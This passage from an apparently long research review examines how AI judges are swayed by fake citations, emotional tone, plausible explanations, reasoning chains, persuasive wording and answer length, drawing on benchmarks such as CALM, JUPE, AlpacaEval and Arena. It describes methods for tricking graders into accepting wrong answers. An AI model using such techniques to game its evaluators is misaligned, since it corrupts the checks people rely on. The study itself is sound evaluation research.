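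Fake citations had a similar effect. The median judge's accuracy rose from 67% to 89% when the citation was in the worse answer, and fell to 31% when it was in the better one. Lukassen and colleagues point out that the rise doesn't show better judging, because the verdicts depended on the citation rather than the quality of the answers.

Emotional tone had the largest effect. CALM used GPT-4-Turbo to rewrite answers to mathematics and science questions in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. When the better answer had one of these tones, the median judge's accuracy fell from 97% to 30%. The median judge changed its verdict on 44% of the cheerful rewrites and on 75–80% of the sad, angry and fearful ones.

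These rewrites were not at all subtle. An angry answer to a question about the price of two cars includes the line "Do I have to spell it out for you?" The judges' prompt also listed helpfulness as a criterion, so a judge that prefers a polite but slightly less clear answer may not be making a mistake.

One of CALM's tests does include an error. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer so that its reasoning made no sense but its final result stayed correct. The other answer was then the better one, and the judge was supposed to switch. After the correction for chance, the number of overlooked flaws per 100 was:

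| Judge | Overlooked flaws per 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 |

Even these low figures for the newer judges may be too high. The measure counts every unchanged verdict as an overlooked flaw, including when the judge preferred the other answer from the start and was right to stay with it. On the fact-based questions, the 2026 judges initially preferred the supposedly worse answer about 2–6% of the time. That could account for most of their recorded oversights, except those of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

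But the test is also very easy. One rewritten answer calculates the price of a pen using unicorn horns and the square root of a dragon's scale. A judge that notices this could still miss a formula copied from the wrong physical system, like the one in Schwartz's draft.

### From preferences to missed errors

Whether these tests are evidence of missed errors depends partly on whether the edits left the content unchanged. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three people check edited sentences from a test about scientific claims. In a first batch of 46 sentences with added padding, a majority of the checkers found that the edit had altered the strength of the claim in 67% of the sentences. The model that wrote the padding had used phrases such as "as is well known", which sound like filler but add a claim.

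A filter for such phrases reduced the figure to 11%. The checkers still disagreed about additions that explained a term, because one of them thought these changed the claim. The researchers eventually dropped both kinds of edit that added length. But the checkers agreed almost perfectly that changes to format, register and word order did not alter the claims.

Soumik's markdown result is more trustworthy than the length result, because the study's only human check covered the markdown pairs. The expanded answers could contain small additional claims, so a judge that preferred them may sometimes have been rewarding extra content, whether or not it was true.

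The CALM rewrites have similar problems. An emotional rewrite can make an explanation harder to follow, and clarity was one of the main differences between the two original answers. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which may be because some damaged the explanation while others changed only its tone. Unusually difficult pairs could produce the same pattern, and Lukassen and colleagues note that only human judgments of the same items could distinguish between these two causes.

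One of the fake citations credits Nelson Mandela with a remark about a bird leaving its nest. An invented quotation is an error, so a judge may be right to mark it down. Only a test with real citations could show whether judges penalise citations in general.

Even when an edit leaves the content unchanged, there is a larger problem with inferring that style hides errors, because neither answer in most of these pairs contains a decisive error. In CALM's tone and padding tests, for instance, both mathematics answers are supposed to be correct, and the worse one is only less clear. A judge that switches its preference from one to the other therefore hasn't accepted a wrong answer.

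The bias score also can't show how heavily a judge weighs presentation against errors, because it is measured on pairs with equal content. Suppose two judges mark answers by points. Both take off 50 for a decisive error, but one adds 1 point for markdown and the other adds 60. Both will choose markdown every time between two equally sound answers, so both have a bias score of +1. But only the second will choose a flawed answer in markdown over an otherwise equal sound one in prose.

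Soumik tested the same five judges for markdown bias and on LLMBar. With the baseline prompt, judges with a stronger markdown bias tended, if anything, to do better on LLMBar. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest bias and the highest LLMBar score, at 83.5%, while GPT-4o had almost no bias and scored 73.4%. Five judges are too few to establish a pattern, and the appealing features in LLMBar's bad answers needn't involve formatting. Still, the comparison doesn't support using a judge's markdown bias as a measure of how often it misses errors.

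A judge can ignore presentation and still miss errors. For example, a judge that accepted everything would pass any test of style bias on single outputs. Chen, Chen and colleagues therefore tested seven judges for both problems. They asked each judge to decide whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. They then measured how often a verdict stayed the same after an edit that left the claim unchanged, and how often it changed after an edit that made the claim overreach. They counted an edit of the second kind only if most of the human checkers agreed that it had made the claim go further.

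On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the harmful ones. They changed it after 44.5% of the edits that extended a claim to a new domain, but after only 21% of those that removed a hedge such as "may". The 21% figure suggests that judges can miss overclaiming even in a single short sentence. These figures may somewhat exaggerate the weakness, since a small increase in a claim's strength can lower a judge's opinion of it without changing the verdict.

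Removing "may" from a scientific claim makes it sound more confident and also changes what is being claimed. Tests of style bias treat confidence as part of the presentation, which a judge should ignore. A judge that had learned to ignore it would miss the error when a claim leaves out a "may" that it needs.

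## Tests that attach a plausible explanation to a wrong answer

In most of the style tests, neither answer contained a decisive error. A more direct test keeps a wrong answer fixed and changes only the text that supports it. If a judge tends to reject wrong answers on their own but accept them with explanations, the explanations are causing false acceptances.

### The same answer with and without an explanation

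Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind, called JUPE, for judges that can read images. Each item has an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. The judge gets no reference answer, but the image should be enough to settle the question. The judge picks one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", and the two "incorrect" verdicts count as rejections.

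The main set has 180 questions about charts, medical images and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini got 84 right and 96 wrong. It also wrote explanations of 80 to 100 words, so length is unlikely to be why a judge misses an error.

Judges saw each answer alone and then with different kinds of text. One kind is a plain explanation that justifies the answer after the fact. For example, an explanation for a chart of national incomes compares the right-hand ends of the lines and concludes that Ethiopia is second from the bottom. Another kind is the reasoning the model wrote while answering. A third is a persuasive version of that reasoning, rewritten using one of 41 persuasion techniques.

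There were also two controls: empty text, which sounds like analysis but contains nothing specific to the image, and mismatched text, which explains the answer to a different question from the same field. The table gives averages across 14 judges, with changes in c and d′ measured from the bare answer.

| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Right answers accepted (%) | Change in c | Change in d′ |
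|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 76.7 | – | – |
| Plain explanation | 70.3 | 87.4 | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Reasoning written with the answer | 71.4 | 88.3 | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive version | 70.1 | 87.4 | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty text | 54.5 | 74.9 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched text | 25.5 | 46.0 | +0.95 | +0.05 |

Plain explanations lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, and the model's own reasoning lowered it by 13.8. When a judge had called a wrong answer with no explanation "definitely incorrect", it accepted the same answer 36–39% of the time after a plausible explanation was added, and called it "definitely correct" 23% of the time. With empty text added instead, the figures were 10% and 7%, which indicates roughly how often verdicts change for other reasons.

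The eight open-weight judges, all fairly small, lost about 20 points on average. Four of the six proprietary judges lost between 4 and 13 points. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

All the judges ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so the results may overstate the problem for judges that reason before answering. When Cai and colleagues prompted six of the open-weight judges to reason first, explanations still raised the judges' ratings of wrong answers by 8 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 points without the prompt. The increase grew to 20–23 points when the explanation and the answer formed a single response, as they do in most real AI output.

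### Threshold or discrimination?

In JUPE, explanations lowered the judges' threshold for accepting an answer (c) by about 0.4 on average, so judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. The small increases in d′, which measures how well judges tell right answers from wrong ones, could be due to chance. Average accuracy barely reflected the lower threshold, falling from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%.

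These judges, however, were weak at telling right answers from wrong ones even without explanations. The published rates imply an average d′ of only about 0.6 for bare answers, and the models themselves answered just 52% of the questions correctly. The margin of error for the change in d′ with plain explanations runs from a loss of 0.16 to a gain of 0.26, so the data don't rule out a loss of about a quarter of the judges' discrimination.

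A second set of 120 questions, about objects in everyday photographs, is more informative because the judges were better at it. Each question has one right and one wrong answer. Across 12 judges, plain explanations lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers from 73.0% to 57.5%, and for right answers from 13.7% to 4.0%. These averages give a d′ of about 1.7 without explanations and 1.9 with them, so explanations did not make the judges worse at telling right answers from wrong ones here either. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the rejection rate fell by at most 4.2 points.

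Cai and colleagues describe the change as a lower threshold for acceptance. But the same rates would result if the threshold hadn't changed and the explanations made every answer look better by the same amount. Signal detection analysis can't distinguish these possibilities, but a stricter threshold would correct for both.

Supporting text can also make judges worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, used factual questions and mathematics problems without images. Judges saw either a model's answer alone or the answer with the model's full reasoning. Without reasoning first, they had to say "certain" if they were sure the answer was right and "uncertain" otherwise. A rejection in this study can therefore mean that the judge was unsure, rather than that it believed the answer was wrong.

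The paper reports false acceptances as a share of all answers. For 500 factual questions, the table converts them to shares of wrong and right answers and adds the d′ calculated from these shares. The first figure in each cell is for the answer alone, and the second is for the answer with reasoning.

| Model that answered | Judge | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Right answers accepted (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
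| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50 → 86 | 84 → 96 | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 30 → 29 | 89 → 83 | 1.73 → 1.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 → 23 | 91 → 75 | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 → 8 | 91 → 56 | 1.88 → 1.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 23 → 91 | 74 → 98 | 1.39 → 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 17 → 87 | 94 → 97 | 2.50 → 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18 → 94 | 78 → 98 | 1.71 → 0.59 |
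| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 → 63 | 92 → 78 | 2.59 → 0.42 |

Qwen3-8B's reasoning misled the weak judge. For example, when asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video was, Qwen3-8B put the song on the wrong album, then gave a consistent account that led to the wrong name. Its reasoning did not mislead the three strong judges in the same way, and Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes use reasoning as evidence.

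The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Claude's verdicts were correct 84.0% of the time when it saw the reasoning, up from 75.8% when it didn't. But the share of right answers it accepted fell from 91% to 56%, and its d′ did not rise. More than three quarters of Qwen3-8B's answers were wrong, so a judge could improve its accuracy on them just by rejecting more. Seeing the reasoning seems to have made Claude more likely to reject answers, but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

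When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, all the judges did badly. GPT-4o accepted 17% of the wrong answers when it saw only the answers, and 87% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude accepted more of the wrong answers and fewer of the right ones, which can't be explained by a general change in how readily it accepted answers. This is much stronger evidence than JUPE's that supporting text can hide errors.

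It isn't clear what made this reasoning so misleading. Tu and colleagues suggest that it looked especially plausible and well structured, but they didn't measure either quality. They also didn't control its length, so some judges may have lost track of an error in a long text.

Reasoning can mislead a judge much less when the judge can check the steps. In a set of 140 mathematics answers, half of them wrong, GPT-4o accepted 1 of the 70 wrong answers without reasoning and 6 with it. Qwen3-8B accepted 37 without reasoning and 59 with it.

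### Rhetoric, relevance and false statements

Persuasive rhetoric doesn't seem to make an explanation more effective at getting judges to accept a wrong answer. In JUPE, persuasive versions worked no better than plain justifications. Cai and colleagues had three AI models rate how much rhetoric each of the 41 techniques produced, and the ratings did not correlate with the techniques' effect on judges. Threats, the most rhetorical technique, lowered rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points, while packing in information, the least rhetorical, lowered it by 14.4.

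In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested rhetoric more directly. They took questions from six mathematics benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors. They then added persuasive wording, such as appeals to authority, popularity or the judge's past verdicts, without adding any mathematics. Fourteen judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5.

The largest average increase from a single technique was 8%, when the average score GPT-3.5 Turbo gave as a judge on one benchmark rose from 3.88 to 4.19. Combining two techniques raised another judge's average by up to 10.6%. Larger models were not reliably more resistant to these techniques.

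Hwang and colleagues conclude that all 14 judges are vulnerable, but their results for GPT-4o don't support that. Its average score rose in only 14 of the 42 combinations of technique and benchmark, and fell in the other 28. They count any rise as a successful attack and average the effect size over the successes alone, so random variation would produce some successes even if the persuasive wording had no effect. GPT-4o tended to mark persuasive answers down, much as newer judges penalized fake citations in the study of typed decision models.

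Even without persuasive wording, the four judges with detailed results gave these wrong solutions average scores of 2.6 to 4.4 out of 5, which is arguably more worrying than the effect of persuasion. Some of that may be reasonable partial credit, since a solution with one mistake can be mostly right. Adding persuasive wording rarely changed a score by more than 0.3 points. The test included no correct solutions, so it can't show whether persuasion affected how well the judges told correct solutions from wrong ones.

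In a pairwise test, one judge compared two sets of solutions to 100 problems. Persuasive wording raised the first set's win rate from 36% to at most 42%. Ties became less common, while the second set's win rate stayed close to its original 41% with most persuasion techniques, so the wording seems to have worked mainly by turning ties into wins for the first set.

Fluency alone did not make judges accept an answer. It mattered more whether the text appeared to support that particular answer. Human annotators found JUPE's mismatched explanations quite readable, rating them 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.7 or more for the genuine ones they rated. But they gave the mismatched texts only 1.9 as reasoning for the proposed answer, against about 4.5 for the genuine ones. Judges shown mismatched text rejected far more answers, including more than half of the right ones.

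Tu and colleagues tried to vary fluency and factual accuracy separately. They kept the answers the same but inserted four true, irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, and then made some of them false. With the true statements at the start, the share of answers that Qwen3-8B accepted fell from 91% to 61%, and the share that GPT-4o accepted fell from 49% to 18%. Making one statement false lowered GPT-4o's share further, to 13%. The true statements had less effect at the end of the reasoning, where GPT-4o accepted 39% of answers.

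The inserted sentences are fluent, so the first change disrupts relevance and flow rather than fluency in the usual sense. It also makes the text longer. Greater suspicion did not lead to better judgment. DeepSeek-V3.1's acceptance rate fell from 24% to 1%, although about 45% of the answers were right, so it must have rejected almost all of the right ones. Judges evidently use the coherence of the reasoning as a sign of whether the answer is right, which can lead them to accept wrong answers that are coherently argued and reject right answers that are not.

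### When an explanation is real evidence

One objection to these studies is that a plausible explanation is often evidence for an answer, so a judge should give it some weight. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and it can produce a plausible explanation for 90% of the right ones but only 60% of the wrong ones. An answer with a plausible explanation then has a 60% chance of being right, up from 50%, so a judge would be correct to become somewhat more willing to accept it.

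Tu and colleagues accept part of this argument. They point out that sound reasoning usually leads to a right answer, but flawed reasoning can too. In their test on school mathematics, DeepSeek-V3.1 got 478 of 500 problems right. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the right answers when it saw them alone and 98% when it also saw the reasoning, which raised its overall accuracy from 66% to 95%. But with the reasoning it also accepted 16 of the 22 wrong answers, up from 5. Showing the reasoning therefore made GPT-4o more accurate overall but much worse at catching errors.

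In JUPE, the mere presence of an explanation carried no information, because the same model produced one for every answer, right or wrong. The judges didn't know this, though, so they could still have had a reason to give explanations some credit. JUPE's controls help to show how much of the shift this could excuse:

- **Empty and mismatched text.** Neither made judges more accepting, so the shift isn't an automatic response to any text that looks like an explanation. But a judge that sensibly used explanations as evidence would also ignore empty text and distrust irrelevant text. These controls therefore don't answer the objection on their own.
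- **Right answers.** If explanations gave judges useful evidence, the judges should have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On average, they showed no clear improvement.
- **Blank images.** Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones for 11 judges. Discrimination fell in 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and type of text. The judges had therefore been getting useful evidence from the images, even when they also had an explanation.
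- **Easy questions.** This control answers the objection most directly. On 70 easy questions, the judges gave the right answer 93% of the time when asked directly, so they had little reason to defer to an explanation. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers on their own, but only about 77% with persuasive explanations. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, and its rejection rate still fell by 6 points.

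The drop on easy questions was only about half as large as on the main set, and three of the 14 judges showed no drop. This is roughly what would happen if judges relied more on explanations when they were less sure of the answer. Some of the shift on hard questions may therefore be reasonable, but this doesn't justify accepting a wrong answer when the judge can work out the right one.

GPT-5.6 Luna's result is harder to interpret. Its d′ on the main set rose by 0.50 with plain explanations, as we would expect under the objection if Luna used them well, but it also rose by 0.29 with empty text, which contained nothing useful. Some of Luna's gain may be chance, or a benefit of having any text to respond to. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter, by about the same amount with real explanations as with empty text, so it seems to have largely ignored the content of the explanations.

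### What judges write when they accept a bad step

A judge's written reasons can give some idea of why it accepted an error. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) started with 450 solutions to competition mathematics problems. Human annotators had approved every step of these solutions. Mittal and Arike had a model replace one step near the middle of each solution with a plausible-looking version that did not follow from the steps before it. Three judges then saw the solution up to and including the replaced step and decided whether that step followed.

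| Judge | Bad steps accepted (%) | Sound steps rejected (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.3 | 11.4 | 2.15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.3 | 29.6 | 2.15 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 10.4 | 2.66 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted the fewest bad steps, but the rates imply that it had a stricter threshold than GPT-4.1 and was no better at telling good steps from bad ones. Of the judges, o4-mini was the best at telling them apart.

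Mittal and Arike also read the reasons o4-mini gave. When it caught a bad step, it tended to point out a conflict with earlier steps, using phrases such as "contradicts prior context". When it accepted a bad step, it tended to affirm it with phrases such as "a valid next step". They suggest that o4-mini relied on how plausible the step sounded instead of checking it. That may be so, but any judge that accepts a step will probably call it valid, whether or not it checked. Mittal and Arike give no counts of these phrases and examined only one judge's reasons.

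The kinds of steps that o4-mini missed are better evidence. Mathematical symbols made up a larger share of the bad steps it caught than of those it missed (0.235 against 0.139 on the paper's measure), while the missed steps more often contained procedural words such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute". A judge can check a changed number or sign against the earlier steps, but a sentence describing what to do next can sound right and be harder to check. o4-mini caught 93–95% of the errors when the replacement changed only a number or an operator, but 81% of the 37 errors that involved moderate rewording.

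Judges also scored solutions with missing steps generously. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the steps in the middle of each solution and asked the judges to rate its completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% deleted, the judges' average scores were still 2.9 to 3.3. The reference score was 2.2, but it came from GPT-4.1, which was told which steps were missing, rather than from people. Some of the missing steps may have been easy for a reader to fill in, as may also have been true of the omissions that people and models overlooked in moral explanations.

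Filling in a missing step that is true and obvious is harmless unless the judge's task is to decide whether a proof is complete. In an example from *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the puzzle is to write proofs that Emma can enter a vault, using only a given list of premises. She can get in with a PIN, a fingerprint or a security escort.

The proof by escort needs exactly two premises. Say that one is "Emma has an escort" and the other is "anyone with an escort may enter the vault". Together they prove the conclusion, and neither does so alone. Now suppose a model writes only this:

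1. Emma has an escort.
2. Therefore, Emma can enter the vault.

The proof is invalid as written because its first statement omits the rule about what an escort allows, although the conclusion is true and the argument sounds fine to anyone who knows what escorts are for. A judge that supplies the missing rule from its general knowledge will pass the proof. It will also pass the same two lines in a puzzle where escorts can take visitors only as far as the lobby. In that puzzle the conclusion might be false, and it would look true only because of the premise the judge had added.

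A formal checker can't make this mistake in the same way. In Wu and colleagues' method, an AI model translates each step into formal logic, and the theorem-proving program Prover9 tests whether the step follows from the premises it cites. Prover9 then tests whether the conclusion follows from all the premises the proof used. Given only that Emma has an escort, Prover9 could not derive that she can enter the vault.

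Wu and colleagues compared this method with three AI judges that also had reference proofs. Its verdicts on validity matched those of human experts for 95% of proofs, compared with 71–84% for the judges. These rates combine false acceptances with false rejections, so they alone don't establish Wu and colleagues' suggestion that formal checking passes fewer fluent but invalid proofs. The method also depends on an AI model for the translation. If that model added the missing rule about escorts, Prover9 would accept the proof.

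## Length and style in leaderboard records

Edited answers allow clean comparisons, but they may not resemble what models ordinarily write. Leaderboards record verdicts on ordinary answers, and researchers can use thousands of these verdicts to estimate how much length and formatting affected the results.

### Predicting the result at equal length

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark of 805 everyday instructions. The tested model and a baseline model both answer each instruction, and an AI judge gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The tested model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. In early 2024, the baseline and the judge were both versions of GPT-4 Turbo.

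This win rate was easy to inflate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%.

Their remedy was to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

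log(p / (1 − p)) = θ + φ · tanh(x) + ψ · γ

Here p is the probability that the tested model wins, and θ is its general advantage over the baseline. The length advantage x is the difference in length between the two answers, in standard deviations. Tanh flattens large differences, because the thousandth extra word presumably matters less than the hundredth. φ measures how much length matters for this model, γ is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψ is how much that difficulty affects the model relative to the baseline. The researchers get the length-controlled win rate by setting x to zero and averaging the predictions over all instructions.

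In a simplified example without tanh and the instruction term, the fitted log-odds of a win are 0.1 + 0.4x, where x is how many standard deviations longer the model's answer is than the baseline's. When x is 1, the log-odds are 0.5 and the model wins 62% of the time. At equal length, the log-odds are 0.1 and it wins 52.5% of the time. In this regression, length therefore accounts for about 10 of the model's 12 percentage points above 50%.

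On the real data, the correction narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also moved a June 2023 version of GPT-4 up 20 places in the ranking. That version's answers were just over half as long as the baseline's.

The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with only 38 models the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena's voters may have favored long answers too, and its ranking did not yet correct for that, so closer agreement with it does not show that the correction removed only bias.

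The estimate is reliable only if each model writes both long and short answers, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out. If the model in the example always wrote answers one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the data would show only that its log-odds at that length were 0.5. The formulas 0.1 + 0.4x, 0.5 + 0x and −0.2 + 0.7x would fit equally well, but they give win rates of 52.5%, 62% and 45% at equal length. AlpacaEval does not check whether a model's answers vary enough in length.

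The correction can also give bad answers too much credit if they are short. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving whole only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to length rather than quality. Adding a penalty on large length effects lowered it to 12.2%.

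### Style control on Arena

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote on which is better. The data therefore reflect human judgments and are relevant to AI judges only as a comparison.

The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and sets the log-odds that model A beats model B to β_A − β_B. In August 2024 the research group that then ran the leaderboard, LMSYS (2024), added a version that corrects for style. This version adds four terms to the regression, for differences between the two answers in length and in the number of markdown headers, bold elements and lists. Each model's strength then estimates how it would do against an opponent with the same style.

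*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, defines the length term as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model, but Arena estimates one for all models. Arena can therefore use data from models whose own answers vary little in length, but it has to assume that length helps every model equally.

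Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. When all four were controlled for, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard has defaulted to scores without style control since August 2025, because style affects votes differently there than in ordinary chat. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes extending style control to emojis and emotional tone.

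In May 2026 Arena started counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats, and found two more biases in them. Voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models made by the same organization as the model that had written the preceding turns. Arena added a term to correct for each bias. Position doesn't affect an answer's quality, so correcting for it is uncontroversial, but extra length can make an answer better.

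Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard on which longer answers also won more often. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth, and controlling for markdown moved o3, which often left its answers unformatted, from ninth to fifth.

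Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests they associated the wait with more careful thought. But models with extended thinking are slower and did better on difficult prompts, so part of this preference may be for better answers. Controlling for loading time alone dropped Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh.

### When longer answers are better

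Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may be correlated with quality. For instance, a worked explanation of a reasoning problem makes an answer both longer and better. If a regression includes length but not the quality of the explanation, the estimated effect of length will include some of the explanation's value.

Suppose that in the earlier example, 0.3 of the 0.4 attributed to length comes from useful steps in the longer answers, and only 0.1 from a preference for length itself. Removing just the bias would lower the model's win rate from 62% to 60%, but the correction removes the full 0.4 and lowers it to 52.5%. The votes would be the same in either case, so we can't tell from them which figure is right.

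Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to separate what length adds from the rest of an answer's quality. They propose that quality, as a judge perceives it, is roughly a sum of two parts:

- **Desirability** doesn't depend on length. It covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language.
- **Information mass** is the amount of information in the answer, and it tends to grow with length. They measure it with conditional entropy, a statistical estimate of how much information the answer contains given the instruction.

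The tests mainly used a GPT-4 model from November 2023 as both writer and judge. Pasting the same answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Prompting the model for illogical or self-contradictory answers also lowered the win rate, although information mass stayed about the same. Prompting it for more detail raised both information mass and the win rate.

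The judge was therefore rewarding more than word count. The results show that both parts matter, but not that they add up as the formula assumes. Conditional entropy also does not measure truth, so an invented detail can add as much information mass as a real one. A judge that rewards information mass could still prefer a longer answer because of its false claims.

Hu and colleagues also built AdapAlpaca, which controls for length before judging rather than afterwards. It has five sets of baseline answers, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000, and compares each answer with a baseline answer from the same range. The table gives win rates for GPT-4's answers under three prompts, the third of which asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

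| Prompt | AI judge, usual baseline (%) | AI judge, length-controlled (%) | People, usual baseline (%) | AI judge, similar length (%) | People, similar length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0 | 35.2 | 10.8 | 28.4 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 65.8 | 54.1 | 61.6 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2 | 49.4 | 66.7 | 57.8 | 58.9 |

With the usual baseline, win rates from the judge were within about 5 percentage points of those from people, and the judge favored detailed answers only slightly more than people did.

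The length-controlled win rate estimates preferences at equal length, so it is fairer to compare it with people's choices between answers of similar length. The gap is then about 6 points for concise answers and 2 for detailed ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that the measure is badly out of line with human preferences, but they compare its 35.2% win rate for concise answers with a 10.8% win rate from people comparing answers of unequal length.

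For the third prompt it is still almost 10 points. People preferred those answers 58.9% of the time at similar length, but the correction left them with no advantage. This suggests that the correction removed some real merit along with the effect of length. The evidence is limited because writing to a word count may have made AdapAlpaca's baseline answers worse, and the preferred answers were not necessarily more accurate.

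The same method can be used to estimate roughly how much of a training gain is due to length. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, lengthened the answers of three Tülu 2 models by about 40–45%. Their gains on AdapAlpaca were 68–84% as large as on AlpacaEval, so most of the improvement remained when the judge compared answers of similar length.

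A length effect estimated from GPT-4's verdicts may not apply to current judges, because the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested tended to mark padded answers down.

### Translation scores that fall with length

Longer texts score worse when the judge's task is to find errors in a translation. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested four methods of quality estimation, which scores a machine translation by comparing it with the original text, without a reference translation. Two of the methods, MetricX-24 QE and CometKiwi, are models trained on human ratings, and the other two prompt Gemini 2.5 models to list errors.

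The researchers took English documents with professionally edited translations into ten languages, which they treated as free of errors. They scored the first segment of one or two sentences, then the first two segments together, and so on up to five. A method without length bias should give all five passages the same score. Instead the scores fell:

| Method | Drop from one segment to five, by language (points out of 100) |
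|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 4.0–8.0 |
| CometKiwi | 1.5–5.6 |
| Gemini, AutoMQM prompt | 1.7–5.3 |
| Gemini, direct prompt | 1.8–8.5 |

On this scale, a minor error lowers the score by 4 points and a major one by 20, so the largest drop equals about two minor errors. With MetricX-24 QE, the score fell in about 80% of the 472 documents.

The result depends on the translations being free of errors. Unnoticed minor errors would explain the largest drop only if there were about one in every two added segments, which seems unlikely in professional work. Explaining the smallest drop would take only about one in every eleven, which is more plausible, especially as professional raters often disagree about minor errors.

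False alarms could produce this pattern even if a judge does not penalise length itself. Suppose a judge has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each correct sentence, independently of the others, and rejects any text with a flagged sentence. It would reject 5% of correct one-sentence texts and 64% of correct 20-sentence texts.

The difference in tasks probably explains part of the contrast with AlpacaEval. A longer answer to an open question can earn credit for additional content, but a translation should contain only what the original does, so extra sentences can only lower its score.

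In a second test, Zhang and colleagues compared shorter and longer translations of the same text that two bilingual raters considered equally good. On average, the two trained methods scored the shorter one higher 50.4–60.4% of the time, depending on the method and the direction of translation. Two of the four averages were below 52%, so this effect is much less consistent than the drop in scores.

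Zhang and colleagues trace the bias in the trained methods to their training data, which contain few long translations without errors. Larger versions of MetricX were no less biased, but retraining MetricX to predict errors per unit of length reduced the bias, mainly in passages of more than three segments.

Zhang and colleagues also planted an error in the first segment and then added sound text after it. If the extra text had hidden the error, scores should have risen as the passage grew, but the researchers report no such pattern. A major error made MetricX's scores steadier as the passage grew, and error severity had no consistent effect on the length bias of the Gemini method they tested. But no passage was longer than about 500 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about an error in a 20-page draft.

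### Preferences without a record of errors

Leaderboard votes rarely show whether the winning answer was wrong. LMArena (2025) released about 140,000 conversations with votes, each recorded as a win for one model, a tie, or "both bad". The data include the full conversations and counts of tokens and markdown elements, but no label for correctness.

"Both bad" comes closest to reporting an error, but a voter might choose it because two correct answers were unhelpful. Scoring systems also discard much of the information in that vote. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of the same data, gives "both bad" the same score as a loss. Scale AI's ranking formula allows only a win for either side or a tie, so "both good" and "both bad" count the same.

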